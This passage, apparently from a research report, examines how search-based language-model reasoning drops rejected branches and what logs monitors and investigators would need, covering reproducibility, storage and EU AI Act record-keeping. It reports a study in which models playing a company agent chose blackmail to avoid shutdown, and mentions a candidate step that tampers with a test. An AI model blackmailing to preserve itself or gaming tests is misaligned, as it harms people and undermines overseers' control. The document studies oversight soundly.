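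Two other results suggest that much of the choice happens outside the written comparison. Even without discussion of the chosen move, the models picked it again on 40% to 68% of turns, presumably because the board or the opening remarks were enough. And for models that considered only a few moves, the list of moves they wrote down was already highly informative about the final choice. In the 140 hand-checked traces, the models considered about six first moves per turn on a board of 36 squares, and the text contains no explanation of why the other legal moves never came up.

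### When failed attempts affect later reasoning

In mathematics, failed branches seem to substantially reduce a model's accuracy when it continues reasoning after them. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took 240 traces with wrong answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They cut each trace off after a failed branch and had the model continue it eight times, with the branch either kept, deleted or replaced by a short summary. When R1 continued from its last failed branch, it reached the right answer 9.7% of the time with the branch kept, 22.6% with a summary and 23.8% with the branch deleted. Deleting either the first or the last failed branch raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points across the two models.

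Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the traces. All of them had ended in failure, so a longer piece of the original text was more likely to contain the cause of the failure. Still, the experiment shows that the finding from four-in-a-row does not extend to every rejected branch. Feng and colleagues let the model write as much as it needed after the deletion, whereas the board-game players had to answer almost at once.

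Failed attempts can also help, as Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, show mathematically. In their model, every remark that identifies a step $a$ as a mistake makes the language model less likely to take that step again:

$$\ell(a) = \ell_0(a) - \eta\, n(a).$$

Here $\ell_0(a)$ is the step's original score, $n(a)$ is the number of times it has been rejected in the text, and $\eta$ is the strength of the effect. With $\eta = 1$, three rejections cut the step's odds relative to any unrejected alternative to 5% of their original level.

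How much the search helps depends on whether the model finds the earliest mistake, because rejecting an early step rules out everything that could follow it. If the model finds it often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only moderately with the length of the solution. If it detects mistakes only in the second half of a 20-step solution, its chance of getting the first step right stays the same for about the first thousand attempts. A long list of rejected attempts may therefore have helped a great deal or almost not at all, depending on which mistakes the model detected.

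Readers of a single chain can also find correct solutions that the model abandoned, but they can't find a correct path that a beam search has dropped. *ARBOR* (2026) found that between a sixth and a third of the failing long chains of thought it examined contained a complete solution of this kind.

### Dropping the exploratory text

Long chains use a lot of memory, so researchers have begun to train models to discard some of their reasoning. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning* (Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a model labels each piece of exploratory reasoning as a "try" and follows it with a short "outcome". The system then removes the try from the context, the text the model can read as it continues. An average try in the training data has 689 tokens and its outcome has 103, about 85% fewer. Average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems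 fell from 73.6% to 67.2%. If an outcome leaves out the real conclusion of a try, the model cannot recover it.

This brings back the original omission in a new form. In the failing-test example, the model might discuss asking the user, rewriting the module and fixing the parser during the try, while the outcome reads "Fix the parser; read dates as day-first". The operator can still keep the full text in a log after it is removed from the model's context. But a user or monitor who receives only the outcomes would learn little more than they would from a surviving trace.

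Summaries could include the rejected options. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists rejected approaches among the things its summaries should preserve. A language model graded each summary in the training data out of ten and sent back those below eight for revision. It gave points for formulas, numbers, named methods, checks, accuracy and putting the result first, but none specifically for rejected approaches. A summary could therefore get full marks without explaining why an approach was abandoned.

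Discarded reasoning can still influence the answer through numbers that a person cannot read. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, and it uses these results to produce later tokens instead of rereading the words. The model writes each summary while the full reasoning is still in its context, so the summary's cached results carry information that its words do not. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed those results from the question and the summaries alone, with the words unchanged, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

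*AbridgeKV* (2026) goes further by omitting the written summary. The model compresses each completed block of reasoning into the cached results of special pause tokens, which have no readable content. Other models search without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in vectors. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, so these switches look like real corrections, but they leave no text for a reader to check.

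### What a reader can recover

A single chain and an external search preserve different information. The table compares them for the case where the reader has the full text of the single chain and the external search uses a value model that outputs only scores.

| | Single chain | External search, surviving trace only | External search, all candidates and scores saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected options | Those the model wrote down | None | All that the policy proposed |
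| Reasons for rejecting them | Often stated, but perhaps not the real cause | None | None |
| How close the choice was | Rarely clear | Unknown | Exact scores |
| Whether a rejected option affected the answer | Requires an experiment | Unknown | Usually follows from the selection rule |
| Options that never became text | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A full single chain of thought is better for an ordinary user than a trace of only the surviving branch, because it would at least show that the system had considered asking which date order was intended. A saved external search may be more useful to an investigator, since the scores and selection rule show why one candidate beat another in that run, even if the reason for each score remains unknown.

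When a system selects among several long chains, as in Anthropic's 256-sample experiment, the reader sees the options rejected within the selected chain but none of the other chains. The selection may also favour chains with few rejected options. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 chains per problem and picked the one with the smallest share of failed steps, which raised accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. A value model trained to predict correct answers could easily learn the same preference. The reader would then tend to see a chain with fewer dead ends than the policy normally writes.

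## What would a log have to record?

To work out why a search kept one path, an investigator needs a record of each candidate and of the settings for the whole run. The search program has nearly all of this information while it runs, and only has to write it to a file before deleting the losing candidates.

### The contents of the record

For each candidate, a log would have to record an identifier and the identifier of its parent, so that a program can rebuild the search tree. It would also have to record the candidate's full text, the policy's probability for that text, every score it received, its rank among its siblings and the rule that removed it. Each score should include the version of the value model that produced it, because a retrained model may score the same text differently.

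These are three of the twelve records for the failing-test example, with invented lengths, probabilities and seeds:

| Field | Fix the parser | Ask the user | Read dates as day-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 1a | 1b | 2a |
| Parent | The question | The question | 1a |
| Text | In full, 52 tokens | In full, 64 tokens | In full, 45 tokens |
| Log-probability under the policy | −31.2 | −38.4 | −27.0 |
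| Random seed | 4101 | 4102 | 4201 |
| Score | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Value model | Version 3 | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Rank among siblings | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Outcome | Kept | Dropped: only the top score survives | Kept |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the chance that the policy writes exactly these words. For "ask the user", −38.4 means about 2 in 10¹⁷. The chance is this small because the same question can be worded in many ways, so it doesn't show how often the policy proposes asking. An investigator still needs the log-probability for any search that uses the policy's probability in its selection rule, as Monte Carlo tree search does.

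The record for the run would contain the prompt, the files the agent had read, and the versions of the policy, the value model and the search software. It would also contain the settings: four candidates per step ($K=4$), one kept ($b=1$), the temperature (how randomly the policy picks each token) and the rule for breaking ties. Ties are more common than one might expect because many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so slightly different scores can round to the same value.

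The log needs a separate field for why the search dropped a candidate, because the score doesn't always show the reason. A candidate that scored 0.69 may have lost to a sibling, fallen below a threshold, been deleted as a duplicate, or still been waiting when the budget ran out. For duplicates, the log should also record how many times the step was generated, since getting the same step in three of four draws suggests that the policy assigns it a high probability.

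For Monte Carlo tree search, the log must also capture visit counts and backed-up values throughout the search, not just in the finished tree. In the earlier example, "fix the parser" ended with six visits and an average of 0.60, after three scores of 0.9 and then three of 0.3. The final numbers would be the same if the low scores had come first, but the average after three visits would have been 0.3 instead of 0.9, and the search might have switched to asking the user much sooner. If the log lists the simulations in order, with the node each one reached and the score it found, a program can recompute every count and average at any point.

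The log also has to include any other statistics the selection rule uses. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. The search chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates and the highest was 100%. The search also used a second statistic, based on how well each move does when played at any later point in a game, and this favoured the chosen move. In a variant of tic-tac-toe, the search chose one move over another with a slightly better estimate because the chosen move had more visits. Someone who saw only the estimated chances would probably think both choices were errors.

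Some systems need more fields. If the system chooses an answer by a weighted vote across paths, the log needs each path's answer and weight. If a model merges drafts, the log needs to list every draft the model read, so a candidate may have several parents. If the value model writes critiques, the log needs the text of each one, including those whose scores were averaged.

### Three levels of detail

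A developer could save the scores alone, the scores with the text, or everything needed to repeat the run exactly.

| Question | Scores only | Scores and text | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close was the choice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would the result have changed without a certain candidate? | Often, from the selection rule | Often, from the selection rule | Yes |
| What did the policy propose? | No | Yes | Yes |
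| Would a newer value model have chosen differently? | No | Yes, among the saved candidates | Yes, including later steps |
| Where would a rejected branch have led? | No | On average, with new rollouts | Exactly, for the recorded seeds |
| Is the log complete and unaltered? | No | No | An auditor can check |

If the log recorded only scores, an investigator could see that candidate 1b lost by 0.02, but not that 1b was a proposal to ask the user or that the candidate that scored 0.12 was a proposal to tamper with the test.

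Adding the text of rejected branches is the largest improvement. It lets a monitor read what the policy proposed, and lets an investigator edit a rejected branch and score it again. It also lets a developer test a new value model on old decisions. If version 4 of the value model gave "ask the user" 0.74 and "fix the parser" 0.70, the developer would know that the update reverses this choice, and could count how many other saved choices it reverses.

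Full replay would let an auditor rerun the search and compare the results with the log, which would reveal a candidate that the operator had removed or rewritten. The auditor could also make the search keep "ask the user" and see what the policy would have written next with the same random numbers. This second check requires a separate seed for each candidate, because if the whole run draws on one stream of random numbers, a change at step 1 can alter the numbers that every later step receives.

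### Why a rerun can produce different text

Seeds and settings are often not enough to repeat a run. A language model computes each token by adding up long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, gives an extreme case:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

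The same request can produce slightly different numbers on a busy server and on a quiet one. Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause is batch size. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the programs on the GPU, the chip that runs the model, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. A common explanation blamed the unpredictable order in which the GPU's many processors finish, but the lab found that this order doesn't cause the differences in a model's ordinary computation.

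The company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. It set the temperature to 0, so the model always took the most probable token, but the runs still produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match at most about 8% of the time. When the company used GPU programs that split their sums the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

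A log would also have to record the hardware, which can affect a model's output even at temperature 0. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation across the twelve was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,200 tokens for answer length. In one comparison, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the most likely word changed. Such near-ties are common in reasoning models, and one different token can change the rest of the text. Computing in 32-bit numbers removed the variation on the competition problems and nearly all of it on the other tests.

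In a search, one different token may change a candidate's score, and the new score may change which candidate survives and everything the policy writes after that. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, but numerical differences have to be handled separately.

Several ways to make output reproducible now exist, but each slows generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, the reproducible version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, added a deterministic mode soon afterwards, along with a seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for reproducible output also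 slowed the other requests processed with it, cutting the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, then recomputes it in a fixed way and rolls back if the results differ. This suits an operator who needs exact replay for only a few requests. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding instead, and argues that this works better when every request has to be reproducible. That would be the case for an operator that logged all its searches for replay.

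Even the deterministic modes can fail to reproduce results exactly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic only if requests with the same prompt and random seed, on a fixed model and setup, produce bit-identical scores for every possible next token. Its tests covered the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. Three of the four configurations passed every test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but all four failed some tests in every category on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

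Two of those categories matter especially for search logs. One was the reuse of stored results for a shared opening, which a search program may do often because all the candidates at a step begin with the same text. The other compared text the model wrote one token at a time with the same text read back in a single pass, which is how an investigator would normally process a saved branch. One SGLang configuration gave identical numbers in only 3 of 384 such comparisons on the Llama model. A tiny mismatch often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but an investigator who recomputes the policy's probabilities from saved text can't count on getting exactly the original values.

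Qin and colleagues built an engine, also called Vosti, that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models, and they support it with computer-checked proofs. The engine generated text faster than vLLM's reproducible modes but more slowly than SGLang's. Exact replay is therefore possible on a system designed for it, if the operator keeps the old model weights, software and type of hardware. Replaying an agent that uses tools also requires the original files and tool results. For most operators, saving the text and scores when the search runs is much safer than saving what they would need to regenerate them.

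### Storage and reading time

Text takes little space to store. At 4 bytes per token, a beam search with 8 candidates at each of 20 steps and 100 tokens per candidate produces 16,000 tokens, or 64 KB. Anthropic's 256-path experiment, which allowed up to 16.4 million tokens per question, could produce about 65 MB per question.

| | Beam search, 20 steps | 256 long paths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only, 4 bytes each | 640 bytes | 1 KB |
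| Surviving trace | 8 KB | 256 KB |
| Text of all candidates | 64 KB | 65 MB |
| All text, a million questions a day, kept for six months | 12 TB | 12,000 TB |
| Scores for every possible next token | 4 GB | 4 TB |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per score. Few operators would want to save that much data, but storing the text of an ordinary beam search is cheap even for a large service. Saving the text of 256 long paths for every question would be expensive, though far less so than generating their 16.4 million tokens.

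An operator could cut the cost by keeping all the text for a few weeks, then deleting most of it and keeping the scores. Saving only a random 1% of runs would cost even less. This sample would be enough to study the value model's general tendencies, but it would miss 99% of the runs that someone later needed to investigate.

Reading the log is the harder problem. At about 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 50 minutes to read the candidates from the small beam search and more than 800 hours to read the 256 long paths. Monitors are faster, but they raise more false alarms when they read every branch.

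Software can also summarise many paths at once. For multiple-choice questions, *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability the model assigns to each answer after every step, then plots all the paths on a map that places steps with similar answer probabilities close together. Paths that led to wrong answers tended to settle on an answer earlier than paths that led to correct ones. A map like this could help an investigator find a group of pruned branches that were heading for a different answer, but it would not show why the value model scored them lower. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues could not apply it to closed models such as GPT-4.

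### Asking a saved tree why

People who use a system are more likely to ask "why didn't it ask me first?" than to look up candidate 1b. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a program that answers such questions from a saved search tree. They tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid game about crossing slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes, and not on a language model's search over reasoning steps. The method could carry over to language model search, since the records it needs (parent-child links, visit counts and values) are much the same.

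The program works in stages:

1. The search saves its tree at every decision.
2. A language model turns the user's question into a structured form with the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns.
3. A set of rules, with a person involved, checks whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer.
4. If the evidence is missing, the program runs new simulations from the neglected branch, without repeating the whole search.
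5. A language model writes an answer from the statistics.

The third and fourth stages matter most for pruned branches. The saved tree has a score of 0.69 for the branch where the system asks the user, and nothing below it. If someone wanted to know why the system didn't ask, a program without the third stage might invent a reason. The third stage would let the program detect that the continuation is missing and have the policy continue from that branch, perhaps with a simulated user to reply.

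New simulations run by an investigator can show where a pruned branch leads, but they were not part of the original decision. A log should therefore mark any node added later. Otherwise, an explanation can easily confuse the information available during the search with what people found out afterwards.

Lu and colleagues wrote 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree. The rules correctly determined whether the tree had enough evidence in all 21 cases. The language model identified the right action for only 15 questions, although it did better on states and paths. The final answers passed all the checks for 15 questions. These checks were lenient because they tested only whether an answer mentioned the key evidence, such as the chosen action and the risk, and not whether its reasoning was sound.

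The paper's sample answer shows why that distinction matters. The question was why the player had moved left. According to the answer, the search rejected "down" and "right" because of their high risks, 34.1% and 60.0%. Later, the answer lists the risk of "down" as 78.4% and that of "left" as 58.4%. If the first figure for "down" were right, it would have been the safest of the three moves, and rejecting it as too risky would make no sense. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for its length and for leaving out another available move, but don't mention the contradiction.

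The answer also has a subtler fault in citing high risk as the reason for rejecting a move. That is a sensible justification, but the move's lower average value is closer to the actual cause. Monte Carlo tree search chooses by values and visit counts, so a separate risk figure affects the choice only to the extent that danger has already lowered the values. The answer gives the average values as −0.733 for "left", −0.761 for "right" and −0.789 for "down".

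Earlier explanation programs were more rigid and less prone to this kind of mistake. Kowalski and colleagues trace the idea of explaining Monte Carlo tree search to a 2021 proposal by Baier and Kaisers. Later programs translated a user's question into formal logic and checked it against the tree. Lu and colleagues object that experts have to rewrite the logic whenever the task changes. Kowalski and colleagues' program avoids this by using only general search statistics, so it can run on a collection of more than 1,400 games. It fills fixed sentences with numbers copied from the search. Kowalski and colleagues admit that the sentences are repetitive and technical, but the program will not turn a risk of 78.4% in the tree into 34.1%. A sensible compromise would be to have a language model interpret the question and phrase the answer while ordinary code inserts every number.

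### Estimating the missing branches without a log

If nobody saved the pruned branches, an investigator with access to the policy can still sample from it repeatedly at the point where the search branched to find out what it tends to write there. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for single chains of thought in *Thought Branches*. They cut a chain after a given sentence and have the model continue it many times, so they can study the range of possible continuations instead of only the one that appeared.

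In the main experiment, four reasoning models played a company's AI agent that could blackmail an employee to avoid a shutdown. From each model, the researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations for every sentence. Models often repeat a removed idea in other words, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the chain. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took only one to four attempts to remove. Removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, though a person reading one chain would probably have taken self-preservation for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

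For the failing test, an investigator could give the policy the original question and draw 100 first steps. If 20 proposed asking the user, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The chance that a pool of four candidates contained the proposal would then be

$$1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59.$$

The investigator could score the new candidates with the value model to estimate how often asking would win. None of this would show whether the policy had proposed asking in the run under investigation. Rare proposals are also easy to miss. A proposal that the policy makes 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 draws.

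The same method works at later steps of a beam search, because the policy generates the next candidates from the surviving text alone. It can fail for a system that merges drafts, because the policy's input also included text that the investigator no longer has. Customers of a commercial product usually cannot use the method. OpenAI, for example, hides the reasoning in pro mode, so customers have no partial path to continue from. Asking the question again samples the output of the whole system, after any selection.

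A handwritten version of a pruned branch is a poor substitute for the saved text. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into chains to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, while sentences the model had produced at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely. The models tended to ignore or overwrite text that did not fit their own reasoning. An investigator who typed "I should ask the user" into the chain and saw the policy keep fixing the parser would therefore learn little about the branch the search had dropped. With the saved text, the investigator could continue from the branch itself.

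Resampling can also mislead if people use it to measure how much a step helped. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, studied chains of thought in which a model seemed to reach a breakthrough, a point after which most continuations succeeded. Often the remaining work had simply become short enough to fit the token limit. To separate the two explanations, Bulut compared continuing with starting again on the same total number of tokens:

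$$\text{advantage}(t) = p(t; B) - R(t + B).$$

Here $p(t;B)$ is the success rate when the model continues from token $t$ with $B$ more tokens, and $R(t+B)$ is the success rate of a fresh attempt with $t+B$ tokens. Suppose the text up to "fix the parser" used 1,000 tokens, and 75% of continuations from there succeed with 1,000 more. If 70% of fresh attempts succeed with 2,000 tokens, the step's advantage is 5 percentage points. If 20% of fresh attempts succeed with 1,000 tokens, comparing against those would give an advantage of 55 points, because it ignores the tokens already used.

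Bulut tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems. In only one of the 178 model-problem pairs did the text so far clearly provide something that a fresh start could not. The text still had some value, because continuing beat restarting in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison. The problem is smaller when an investigator compares two sibling branches of similar length, such as "fix the parser" and "ask the user", and gives both the same budget.

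### What no log contains

A log contains only the options the policy put into words. If the policy proposes asking the user in 5% of draws, 81% of runs with four draws will contain no such proposal. The logs of those runs would look the same as logs from a policy that never proposes it. Resampling can distinguish the two policies, unless the proposal is very rare.

Nor does a log contain the cause of a score, although the saved text lets an investigator test possible causes.

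### Who would keep the log?

Only the operator of the search can create the log, and it has reasons to keep the log private or not to make one. Rejected branches can contain personal information that never reaches the answer. A system that screens job applicants might guess at an applicant's health in one branch, then drop that branch in favour of another. Saving the rejected branch preserves the guess, and the applicant would have a fair claim to see it if they asked for their data.

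The log is also commercially valuable, because a competitor could use its thousands of scored texts to train an imitation of the value model. Companies that hide even the selected reasoning are unlikely to give customers the rest. A user could still receive a short notice with the number of candidates, the margin and a description of the runner-up. For the failing test, it might read: "Four options considered. Asking which date order you intended came second, 0.69 to 0.71." From this the programmer would learn that asking about the date order scored almost as high as the chosen option, which is the most important information missing from the surviving trace. The notice would reveal very little about the value model.

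Incident investigators need more, including the full text of every branch and when the policy wrote it. They also depend on the operator having saved the text before anyone knew there would be an incident.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record "events" automatically over their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. *Article 19* will require providers to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. That duty covers only logs under the provider's control. A company that built a hiring tool on a service like OpenAI's pro mode could save its prompts, the answers and the token counts, but it would not control any record of the service's internal search.

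These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new start date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The law's rules for general-purpose models stay on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office carry out inspections and compel companies to produce information for some systems built on such models. The office could perhaps use those powers to obtain a search log that already exists.

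Article 12 does not mention rejected candidates or scores, and whether a pruned branch counts as an "event" is debatable. A regulator could argue that a branch containing a warning counts because the warning helps to identify a risk. The article's only detailed list suggests a narrower reading. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, and it requires a record of the input that led to a match but does not mention near misses. An operator that saved inputs, outputs and errors would probably satisfy the present wording. A coding assistant that repairs a date parser would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

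Current guidance doesn't go much further. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends an "inference log" that records each use of the model and its details. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, existing logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper calls this inadequate for high-risk work, but the fields it proposes adding are about the people involved, such as who had authority over a decision and when someone checked it.

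Developers could log pruned branches with OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing software. It gives each operation an identifier and a link to its parent, and developers can attach their own fields. A search program could save each candidate as one operation, with its text, score and reason for removal. This needs no new standard, although a shared list of fields would make it easier for outside investigators to compare systems.
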